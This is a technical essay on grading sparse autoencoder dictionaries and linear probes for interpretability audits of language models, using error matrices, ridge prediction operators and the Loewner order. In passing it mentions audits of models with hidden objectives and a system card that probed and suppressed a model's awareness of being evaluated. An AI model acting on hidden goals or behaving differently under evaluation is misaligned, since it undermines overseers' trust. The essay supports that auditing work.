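# Ranking feature dictionaries and probes when quality is a matrix, not a number

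## What is being ranked, and why is one score not enough?

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 entries. Activations interest safety researchers because they can contain information that never appears in the model's output, such as whether a request is harmful.

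Raw activations are hard to interpret, though. A single entry tends to be large in many unrelated contexts, so labelling the entries one by one gets nowhere. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents far more features than an activation has entries, giving each feature a direction of its own and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

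$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where $x$ is the activation, the $f_j$ are feature directions, $m$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$, and all but a few of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any one token.

Researchers therefore replace the activation with something simpler, such as a sum of a few labelled directions or a score for one concept. Both are lossy representations, so the whole activation can't be recovered from either. Two representations can lose about the same amount of information but lose different information, which makes them hard to rank.

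### Dictionaries and probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy activations under a restriction. Its encoder turns the activation into a code $z$, and its decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The code usually has many more entries than the activation, but $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a few of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Together, the columns form the feature dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, aiming for 80 or 160 active directions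 per token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million directions on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

The basic training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values in the code, which pushes them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the designer will accept for a sparser code. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest entries of the code, a variant known as TopK. Neither version of the loss includes a term for meaning. Someone has to look at the texts that make a given entry large and find a label for it ("Arabic text", say). Researchers hope that sparsity makes such labels possible.

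A probe starts from the label instead. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) recorded the activations produced by 450 prompts marked safe or unsafe and fitted a linear classifier with the score $w\cdot x + b$. Only the component of the activation $x$ along $w$ affects that score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, describes the same kind of score averaged over the tokens of a prompt, with a safeguard that is triggered above a set threshold. Their study, which also covers more elaborate probes, informed the misuse detectors that Google runs on Gemini.

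A probe clearly loses information, since it keeps one number out of several thousand, and a bank of fifty linear probes keeps at most fifty. The loss in an SAE is easier to overlook because the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ has as many entries as the activation $x$. For example, the SAEs that Deshpande (2026) trained on GPT-2 small in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* rebuild 768 numbers from about 32 active features. Keeping those features fixed imposes about 32 linear conditions on the activation, which leaves more than 700 independent directions in which it can shift slightly without changing the code or the reconstruction. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this loss to explain Kantamneni and colleagues' disappointing finding that, on 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers that used an SAE's code did no better than classifiers that used the activation itself.

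### What auditors want from a stand-in

An audit is a specific question about a representation. Many audits use a readout, which is a linear function of the representation. The standard example is a probe's score. A readout can be frozen, keeping the weights it had on the original activations, or refitted, learning new weights on the stand-in. If a stand-in were a perfect copy of the activations except for a rotation of the whole space, refitted readouts would lose nothing, but frozen ones could fail badly, and so could the later layers of the model, whose weights are also frozen.

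The simplest goal is to detect a concept that the auditor can name beforehand. For example, the auditor may want to know whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Answering such a question requires preserving only one direction of the activation.

Other auditors want to find a concept they could not have named. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful here, because a dictionary lists candidate concepts without anyone specifying them first. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes audits of models with hidden objectives, where auditors look for the root cause using behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools. Anthropic included SAE features among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The stand-in can also be text. The research digest *AI Safety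 at the Frontier* reports on natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written explanation and then rebuild the activation from that text. During the audit of Opus 4.6, they helped to trace unprompted replies in Russian to malformed training data, a problem no one would have trained a probe to find.

A third use is predicting behaviour. An auditor may want to know from the activations whether a model is about to refuse, or whether the model would behave the same if the reconstruction replaced the activation. Testing the second is necessarily a frozen audit, because the downstream layers are not retrained.

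Finally, some auditors want to change a model's behaviour. He et al. used SAE features to push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, including harmless ones. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, investigators both read and edited one concept, probing the model's internal representations of being under evaluation and also inhibiting them. A direction that works for reading may not work for editing, because it can track a concept faithfully and still have little effect when someone turns it up or down.

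### The usual scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out the basic difficulty in grading an SAE: nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against them. The field relies on substitutes, and the oldest is mean squared error (MSE), $\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between activation and reconstruction averaged over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial stand-in that always outputs the mean activation:

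$$\text{normalized MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a ratio of 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. Korznikov and colleagues report one minus this ratio and call it explained variance. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same name for a slightly different formula, whose numerator is the variance of the error $x-\hat{x}$ summed over the coordinates. The two formulas agree when the errors average to zero. If every reconstruction is off by the same constant vector, only the first formula lowers the SAE's score.

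Sparsity has its own score, $L_0$, the average number of nonzero entries in the code. Reconstruction error means little without it, since more active features make reconstruction easier. Even together, the two scores can mislead. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could explain nothing and still reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, by having one direction for each possible activation.

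Loss recovered measures the effect on the model. Researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and record the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token (lower is better). They compare it with the cross-entropy of the untouched model, $H_{\text{orig}}$, and with that of the model when the activation is set to zero, $H_0$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

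where $H^*$ is the value with the reconstruction. The trouble is the baseline. Zeroing the activation wrecks the model, so $H_0$ is huge and almost anything looks good beside it. With invented figures: if the untouched model scores 3.0, the zeroed one 12.0 and the reconstruction 3.3, loss recovered is 97%, although a rise of 0.3 is a serious loss of ability. The real case is just as stark. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Many researchers now report the plain rise in loss alongside the ratio or instead of it.

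These scores do not always improve together on the same dictionaries. When He and colleagues allowed more active features, the model generally recovered more of its original performance, but explained variance hardly changed. An auditor who looked only at explained variance would have seen little reason to prefer the denser code.

A dictionary can also score well and still fail at its purpose. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, some common and most rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all frequent ones. This is to be expected because explained variance averages over tokens, so a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens adds almost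 nothing to the error, however badly the SAE handles it. Real models may not be built from random directions like these, so the percentages probably don't carry over. The mechanism should, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

One response is to merge several scores into one. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which compares eight types of SAE on a model that plays Othello, rescales four metrics so that the worst configuration in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages them with equal weights to find each type's best configuration. This gives a clear winner, but equal weighting is still a choice, and the result depends on which configurations are in the pool. Adding one terrible configuration can widen a metric's range, which shrinks the rescaled differences between the other configurations and can reverse the order of two that have not changed.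 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) chose not to merge the metrics in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE tests.

### Errors in every direction: a 2-by-2 example

Imagine activations with only two entries. A stand-in makes an error $e = x-\hat{x}$ on each token. Let $u$ be a direction, that is, a vector of length one, and let the audit be a frozen readout of $u\cdot x$. On the stand-in this readout is wrong by $u\cdot e$, and its average squared error is

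$$\mathbb{E}[(u\cdot e)^2] = u^\top M u, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[ee^\top].$$

An expression of the form $u^\top M u$ is a quadratic form. The matrix $M$ is an error matrix: put in any direction and out comes the error of that audit. Consider three dictionaries with the error matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0\\0&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

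The diagonal entries are the errors on the two coordinate directions. The off-diagonal 1 in $A$ means that errors on the two coordinates tend to have the same sign, so they add up when a readout adds the coordinates and partly cancel when it subtracts one from the other. The quadratic form for $A$ is $2u_1^2+2u_1u_2+2u_2^2$, which equals 3 in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 1 in the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

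| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, first coordinate | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Error, second coordinate | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Error, sum direction | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Error, difference direction | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Trace | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Determinant | 3 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The values 3 and 1 are the eigenvalues of $A$. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Av=\lambda v$, so the matrix scales $v$ without turning it. For a symmetric matrix, the largest and smallest eigenvalues are also the largest and smallest values of the quadratic form over all directions. Here, 3 is the value for the worst audit and 1 is the value for the best.

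The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For an error matrix, it is the mean squared error (MSE), because $\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$ adds up the squared errors on the coordinates. It also equals the number of dimensions times the average squared error over all directions. MSE is therefore a sensible summary for an auditor whose questions are spread evenly over activation space, but few auditors have such questions. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. If the errors are Gaussian, its square root is proportional to the area of the ellipse that contains a fixed share of them.

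$A$ and $B$ tie by trace, and $C$ comes last. $A$ ranks first by determinant but last by largest eigenvalue. Each of these numbers gives a total order, in which any two dictionaries either tie or one ranks higher. The rankings disagree only because they use different numbers.

The Loewner order compares two dictionaries in all directions at once by checking whether the difference between their matrices is positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite when its quadratic form is never negative, or equivalently when it has no negative eigenvalue. The difference $C-B$ has the eigenvalue 0.5 twice, so $C$ has the larger error in every direction and $B$ dominates it. The difference $C-A$ has eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5, so $A$ is better for some audits and $C$ for others, and the two are incomparable. The Loewner order is therefore a partial order, meaning that it leaves some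 pairs unranked. It can still rule out $C$, because $B$ is better however the audits are weighted. The choice between $A$ and $B$ depends on the audit.

### A table of scores is not a quality matrix

A benchmark gives each dictionary a list of numbers, one per test. These lists also have a natural partial order, in which one dictionary dominates another if it is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. This order is similar enough to the Loewner order that the two can be confused.

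Suppose a benchmark tested only the two coordinate directions in the example. $A$ would score 2 and 2, and $C$ would score 2.5 and 2.5, so $A$ would dominate $C$ in the table. $A$ and $B$ would have identical scores. But the benchmark left out the sum direction, and $C$ is better than $A$ for anyone who needs it. Domination in the matrix sense implies domination in any table of these linear audits, but domination in a table doesn't imply domination in the matrix sense. Adding tests to a table can reveal that the apparent winner is worse in some directions.

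The matrix shows how the audits are related. In a two-dimensional space, three numbers determine the error in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of the difference between two matrices shows whether one error is at least as large as the other in every direction. But the matrix is much larger than a set of test scores. For activations with 4,096 entries, a symmetric matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, whereas the largest probing test that Chanin examined has 113 datasets.

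Tables and error matrices also make dictionaries incomparable for different reasons. A table's columns often measure different kinds of thing, such as loss recovered and how well a language model can guess what a feature responds to, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. In an error matrix, every direction has the same unit. Two dictionaries are incomparable there because their errors point in different directions, and a better-designed scale would not help. Deshpande proves that this can happen even when the familiar metrics are equal. He constructs two reconstructions of the same data with equal squared error, one active feature per example, and the same average loss over refitted readouts, yet each preserves a readout that the other damages. He measures the loss over refitted readouts with a separate distortion matrix.

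A benchmark and a matrix each cover things the other misses. A benchmark can test properties that no quadratic form captures, such as whether people can understand a feature or whether turning it up changes what the model does. A matrix covers linear questions that nobody thought to put in the benchmark, which an auditor looking for the unexpected should worry about most.

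## How can the quality of a representation be a matrix?

The same stand-in can do well with one kind of readout, frozen or refitted, and badly with the other, so each kind needs its own matrix. The matrix for frozen readouts is the $M$ from the 2-by-2 example, written $V$ from here on. Deshpande proposed a matrix for refitted readouts in July 2026, building on older work on comparing neural networks.

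### Frozen readouts: the matrix V

On a token with reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, a frozen probe with weights $w$ is wrong by $w\cdot e$. Its squared error is $w^\top (ee^\top)\, w$, where $ee^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of the errors on coordinates $i$ and $j$. Averaging these matrices over all tokens gives $V$, and the probe's mean squared error is $w^\top V w$.

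Suppose a dictionary makes the errors $(2,2)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,0)$ on four tokens. The average of the four tables is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which is dictionary $A$ from the earlier example. A probe with weights $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has squared errors of 8, 2, 2 and 0 on these tokens. Their mean is 3, as $w^\top V w$ predicts. The squared lengths of the four errors are 8, 4, 4 and 0, so the mean squared error is 4, the trace of $V$.

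The example also shows why "frozen" needs a precise meaning. The four errors average to $(1,1)$, so part of the reconstruction error is a constant vector. An auditor who keeps the weights but resets the probe's threshold would remove that part. Subtracting the table for the constant vector from $V$ then leaves the identity matrix, so the sum direction does no worse than any other.

Mean squared error weights all directions equally, but an auditor with a set of frozen readouts $w$ can average $ww^\top$ over the set to get a task weighting $W$. The average error over the set is then $\operatorname{tr}(WV)$. A language model already has such a set, because its last step is a frozen linear map from the final activation to logits, the scores for each possible next token. This map stretches some directions more than others. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026)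 give an example where one direction is multiplied by 100 and another by 1, so equal errors in the two directions count 10,000 to 1 in the squared error of the logits.

Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the logits and on a version with the stretching removed. Either version can be converted exactly into the other, so the two SAEs received the same information. In all 18 settings, across three language models, the SAEs trained without the stretching reconstructed better when the error was measured without it. When the error was measured on the logits, the logit-trained SAEs did better in 17 of the 18. On artificial data, where the true features were known, the better choice depended on how they had generated the data. Removing the stretching raised the average match with the true features from 0.50 to 0.84 in one case and lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 in another. I take from this that the weighting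 has to come from the auditor's purpose, since it can't be derived from $V$.

The size of an entry in $V$ also means little unless it is compared with how much the activations vary. For a probe $w$, the natural comparison is between $w^\top V w$ and the variance of the probe's score. Normalized MSE instead divides the total squared error by the total variance, which a single direction can dominate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in the middle layers of ten language models, where 70–99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. The cause is a handful of huge values, called massive activations, at a few coordinates and token positions.

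The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, yet left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Less than 0.3% of the squared error lay along the dominant direction. The trace of $V$ therefore included the error outside that direction, but dividing by the enormous total variance made it look about 890 times smaller. Someone who has $V$ and the covariance of the activations can avoid this by computing the ratio of error to variance in the direction they care about.

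### Refitted readouts: the distortion matrix

With a refitted probe there is no fixed $w$ to put into a formula, because the weights depend on the stand-in. What stays fixed is the target: a list $y$ with one number per token that the probe should predict, such as 1 for tokens in harmful requests and 0 for all others. Deshpande stacks the activations of $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$ and fits the probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimize

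$$\frac{1}{n}\|Xw-y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength is $\lambda$. The minimum has an exact formula, $w = (n\lambda I + X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. The probe's predictions on the same tokens are $Xw$, which is the target $y$ multiplied by the matrix

$$K_X = X\,(n\lambda I + X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The matrix $K_X$ is the ridge prediction operator, which has a row and a column for each token and does not depend on the target. Multiplying it by any target $y$ gives the predictions of the best penalized probe for $y$, so one matrix covers every linear probe an auditor might fit to these tokens.

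The reconstructions $\hat{X}$ have an operator of their own. The difference $\Delta = K_X - K_{\hat{X}}$ turns a target into a list of changes, one for each token's prediction. The sum of the squared changes is

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 = y^\top \mathcal{A}\, y, \qquad \mathcal{A} = \Delta^\top\Delta .$$

This $\mathcal{A}$ is the readout distortion matrix. The formula looks like $w^\top V w$, but $w$ is a direction in activation space and $y$ is a labelling of particular tokens. For GPT-2 small, $V$ has 768 rows, while each $\mathcal{A}$ has 128 because Deshpande worked with groups of 128 tokens. Low distortion on one group doesn't guarantee low distortion on another.

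An average over targets requires a task weighting, $\Sigma_y = \mathbb{E}[yy^\top]$, and the result is

$$D^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y \mathcal{A}).$$

If $\Sigma_y$ is the identity, all labellings of the tokens count equally, and $D^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$. Most of those labellings don't correspond to any concept anyone would name. An auditor with particular concepts in mind can choose a $\Sigma_y$ that puts the weight on those concepts instead.

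### Equal scores, different losses

The two tied reconstructions mentioned earlier come from Deshpande's Proposition 1, and a small case is easy to work by hand. Take two tokens with the activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $X$ is the 2-by-2 identity. Let $\lambda = 0.5$, which makes $n\lambda = 1$. Each reconstruction stretches one entry to 1.5:

$$\hat{X}_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{X}_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

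For a diagonal matrix, the operator turns each entry $t$ into $t^2/(t^2+1)$. An entry of 1 becomes 0.5, and an entry of 1.5 becomes $2.25/3.25 \approx 0.692$. The change is 0.192, and its square is 0.037. The two distortion matrices are therefore

$$\mathcal{A}_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.037&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{A}_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.037\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both reconstructions have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one active feature per token. Under the identity weighting, both have $D^2 = 0.037$, summed over the two coordinate targets. But the first reconstruction leaves predictions for the target $(0,1)$ unchanged and changes those for $(1,0)$, while the second does the reverse, so neither dominates the other in the Loewner order.

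A task weighting breaks the tie. If the target $(1,0)$ has weight 0.9 and $(0,1)$ has weight 0.1, the first reconstruction has a weighted average distortion of 0.033 and the second 0.0037. The second is better for this task, although its distortion on $(0,1)$ is still 0.037. Deshpande proves that, for a diagonal weighting like this one, the distortion on a target is at most the weighted average divided by that target's weight. For $(0,1)$ the bound is $0.0037/0.1 = 0.037$, which equals the actual distortion. A low weighted average therefore limits distortion tightly on heavily weighted targets but only loosely on the others.

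The two error matrices also differ, although their traces are equal. The entry 0.125 is first on the diagonal in one matrix and second in the other. The example therefore does not show that reconstruction error is uninformative.

Distortion can make a probe more accurate. On the target $(1,0)$, the probe fitted to the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first token, and the probe fitted to $\hat{X}_1$ predicts 0.692. The correct answer is 1, so using $\hat{X}_1$ improves the fit. $\mathcal{A}$ measures how far predictions move, in either direction. A dictionary that made a concept easier to read than it was in the activations would therefore get a worse distortion score, and an auditor who cares about accuracy has to measure it separately.

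### Rotations and the ridge penalty

Proposition 5 identifies the stand-ins with no readout distortion at all. For a fixed positive penalty,

$$K_X = K_{\hat{X}} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad XX^\top = \hat{X}\hat{X}^\top .$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the inner product of two tokens' activations. The proof uses the identity $K_X = I - n\lambda\,(XX^\top + n\lambda I)^{-1}$, which can be solved for $XX^\top$, so the operator and the inner products determine each other. If the activations and their reconstructions have the same number of entries, equal inner products mean that $\hat{X} = XQ$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$, so the reconstruction is a rotation of the original, possibly with a reflection.

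If a stand-in rotates the two tokens above by a quarter turn, $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ becomes $(-1,0)$. The inner products stay the same, and a refitted probe performs as well as before. But the errors are $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, so $V$ is the identity matrix and every frozen readout of length one has a mean squared error of 1. This is worse than the error of 0.5 from a stand-in that outputs only zeros.

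| Stand-in | Total squared error | Frozen readout, first coordinate | Frozen readout, second coordinate | Refitted, target (1,0) | Refitted, target (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry stretched | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Second entry stretched | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Quarter turn | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model's later layers are frozen too, so Deshpande's training objective keeps ordinary squared error alongside the distortion term to tie the reconstruction to the original coordinates.

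In the other direction there is a guarantee, though a weak one. With the identity weighting,

$$D^2 \le \frac{(\|X\|+\|\hat{X}\|)^2}{(n\lambda)^2}\,\|X-\hat{X}\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|X\|$ is the largest singular value of $X$ and the last factor is the total squared error. A small enough reconstruction error therefore forces the distortion to be small. For the stretched reconstructions the bound is 1.56, about 42 times the true value of 0.037, so it would rarely settle a choice between two real dictionaries.

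The bound also gets worse as the penalty shrinks, even though the distortion can approach zero. Without a penalty, stretching an entry to 1.5 is harmless, because the probe can make the same predictions with two thirds of the weight on that entry. In the example, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.005 lowers $D^2$ from 0.037 to 0.00003.

This problem is severe for small groups of tokens. A group of 128 activations with 768 entries each will usually be linearly independent, so an unpenalized probe can fit any labelling of the group perfectly, and $K_X$ becomes the identity matrix. The same happens for any reconstruction whose rows are linearly independent, so the distortion is zero whatever the dictionary has lost. A very large penalty is no better, since it pushes all predictions towards zero. In the language-model experiments, Deshpande avoids both extremes by choosing $\lambda$ so that the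 average diagonal entry of $K_X$ is 0.25. This is sensible, but other choices are possible, and a distortion score means little unless the choice is reported with it.

### Where the idea came from

Prediction operators come from research on how similar two neural networks are. Two networks may have different numbers of units, in which case we can't subtract one's activations from the other's. But probes on both networks make predictions for the same inputs, and those predictions are easy to compare.

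In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) turned this into a distance between representations. They fit a ridge regression from each network's activations to the same target and measure how much the predictions differ. The distance is the largest difference over all targets of a fixed size. If the ridge penalty is positive, the distance is zero only when one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other, the same condition as in Proposition 5.

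Their formula doesn't quite match that definition. A worst case over targets should be the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{A}$, but they compute the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. The mismatch comes from a step in the proof that in effect allows a different worst target for each input. The trace is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, so it is still a valid upper bound on the difference for any single target, but it can be far too large when the differences are spread over many targets.

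Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on ridge regression. They gave random labels to 5,000 images, fitted regressions to the activations of 37 pretrained image classifiers, and compared the predictions for every pair of networks. At each penalty they tried, GULP with the matching penalty tracked the differences in predictions better than the rival measures did. But in preliminary experiments with logistic regression, GULP failed to predict how the probes would generalize. This matters for auditing because many probes used there are logistic classifiers.

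GULP's groupings also changed as the penalty $\lambda$ shrank toward zero. It grouped networks trained on handwritten digits by depth at $\lambda = 10^{-2}$, but largely by the rank of their activations (the number of independent directions in use) at $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. At a penalty of zero, GULP reduces to a distance based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that treats two representations as identical if an invertible linear map connects them.

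*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that several popular similarity measures belong to the same family. Each measure in the family corresponds to a way of penalizing the size of a readout's output and the size of its weights. Each combination of penalties gives an operator $K_X$ for a network with activations $X$. If a second network has activations $Y$, the agreement between the two networks' readouts on a target $z$ is $z^\top K_X K_Y z$. Averaging over uncorrelated targets with equal variance gives $\operatorname{tr}(K_X K_Y)$.

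Penalizing only the weights, and rescaling so that identical representations score 1, gives linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most widely used similarity scores. Penalizing only the output gives CCA. With both penalties, the average squared difference between the readouts is the squared GULP distance. A high CKA means that readouts fitted separately to two representations agree on average over all labellings of the data, though they may still disagree on a particular labelling. Without the usual centering step, which would remove too much of a two-token example, CKA gives both stretched reconstructions a score of 0.93.

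Harvey and colleagues also worked out the best and worst agreement over all targets of length one, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$. The standard measures leave these out, although they are no harder to define than the average. Another popular measure, the Procrustes distance, is the gap that remains after rotating one set of activations as close as possible to the other. Harvey and colleagues proved that, after suitable rescaling, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The converse holds only when the difference between the two operators is concentrated in a few directions.

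### What has followed

Researchers still use GULP as a similarity measure. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026), for example, computes it with a penalty of 1, as the distance between two regularized operators. Other researchers have changed what the average measures.

One change is to make some tasks more likely than others. In *Task Priors* (2025), Patel and Balestriero treat a classification task as more probable if it puts images that a reference model represents similarly into the same class. They then compute the mean and variance of a model's score over all such tasks, without training a probe. Among the models they compared, those with higher means tended to have lower variances. EfficientNet scored best, but the task weighting depends on the reference model, which was itself an EfficientNet, so the weighting may have favoured it.

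Representations can also be compared by finding where they differ most, rather than by averaging. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) describes each model by its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the representation responds to small changes in an image. The method then finds a pair of image changes on which a set of models differs most. An auditor choosing between two dictionaries could similarly look for the readouts on which they differ most and ask whether any of those readouts matters.

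Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, question the restriction to linear readouts. They define similarity by what a chosen family of predictors can extract, so two representations can differ for a linear probe but be equivalent for a more flexible one. They also stress that similarity depends on the direction of comparison. A network layer maps its input to its output, but often no map recovers the input from the output. Likewise, an SAE's reconstruction can always be computed from the activation, but the activation generally can't be computed from the reconstruction. Readout distortion and GULP are symmetric, so they don't show which of two representations has lost the information.

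*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines what a similarity score implies about how a network works. It studies deep linear networks, in which many different hidden representations can compute the same function. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs, gave unpredictable scores even for networks that computed the same function. It was reliable only when extra constraints left a single possible pattern.

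Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found the opposite failure. They trained small image networks on handwritten digits, some with an added loss that made each hidden unit specialize in one digit. With the added loss, accuracy stayed at about 98.5% and CKA with the ordinary networks at 0.976, but a measure of how the units were organized fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and accuracy on heavily blurred digits fell from 32% to 28%.

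The organization of individual units matters even more for a feature dictionary, whose purpose is to give each entry of the code a meaning. Rotating the code would leave its prediction operator unchanged but would mix every labelled feature with the others. $V$ cannot detect this problem either, because it depends only on the reconstruction, and the decoder could undo the rotation.

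## When is one representation better for every audit?

An auditor who cannot predict which questions will matter wants a dictionary that is at least as good as the alternative on all of them. For linear audits, comparing the two error matrices shows whether either dictionary meets this standard. The general problem, in which the auditor may ask any question, is called "comparison of experiments", and statisticians have worked on it since about 1950.

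### The Loewner order

Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the frozen-readout error matrices of two dictionaries. $V_1$ lies below $V_2$ in the Loewner order, written $V_1 \preceq V_2$, when $V_2 - V_1$ is positive semidefinite. For any readout $w$,

$$w^\top V_2 w - w^\top V_1 w = w^\top (V_2 - V_1)\, w .$$

The left side is the second dictionary's error on $w$ minus the first's. By definition, the right side is nonnegative for every $w$ exactly when $V_2 - V_1$ is positive semidefinite. So $V_1 \preceq V_2$ if and only if the first dictionary has no greater error than the second on any frozen linear readout. The same argument applies to refitted readouts, with distortion matrices in place of $V_1$ and $V_2$ and a target $y$ in place of $w$.

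If one representation dominates another, its average error over audits is no larger, because a task weighting $W$ is a sum of terms of the form $ww^\top$ and so $\operatorname{tr}(WV_1) \le \operatorname{tr}(WV_2)$ for every $W$. It also still dominates after the activation space is stretched. If a linear map $T$ turns each error $e$ into $Te$, the error on $w$ after stretching equals the error on $T^\top w$ before it. A dominating SAE would therefore have done better on both versions of the logits in Xiao and Wilson's experiments. In 17 of the 18 settings, each SAE did better only on its own version, so those pairs are incomparable.

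If one dictionary dominates another, the trace, determinant and largest eigenvalue of its error matrix are no greater. So if two of these scores rank a pair of dictionaries in opposite orders, the pair is incomparable. The pair may still be incomparable if all three scores give the same order. For example, the matrix with 1 and 3 on its diagonal is better on all three scores than the matrix with 4 and 2, but has a larger error on the second coordinate.

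One stand-in can dominate another when it is a repaired or extended version of it. Suppose an SAE's code $z$ is fixed and only its linear decoder can change. The least-squares prediction of $w\cdot x$ from $z$ is $w\cdot(Dz)$, with the same matrix $D$ for every $w$, so the decoder with the lowest mean squared error also has the lowest error on every frozen readout. Trained decoders can miss this optimum because training often constrains them. Deshpande's SAEs, for example, keep every decoder column at length one. Refitting the decoder takes little compute and does not increase the error on any linear audit, at least on the data used for the fit. But this argument only ranks decoders for the same code, so it can't rank two separately trained SAEs, which have different codes.

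A designer can also build in a guarantee for all linear readouts. Wang and Li (2026), in *Protected Unbiased Sparsification*, start with a row of attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token. They replace it with a random row that has few nonzero entries and is correct on average. They prove that the new row's error covariance is bounded by a fixed multiple of a reference covariance, which is the covariance of a single random draw after correcting for the totals they choose to preserve. For 24 weights cut to 8, with two independent totals preserved exactly, the multiple is about 0.13, so the error in any linear quantity that later layers compute from the row has at most about 13% of the reference variance. Even with this guarantee, the method may not be the best for a given purpose. In their long-context tests, keeping the largest weights scored highest on the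 RULER benchmark.

### The largest gain and the largest loss

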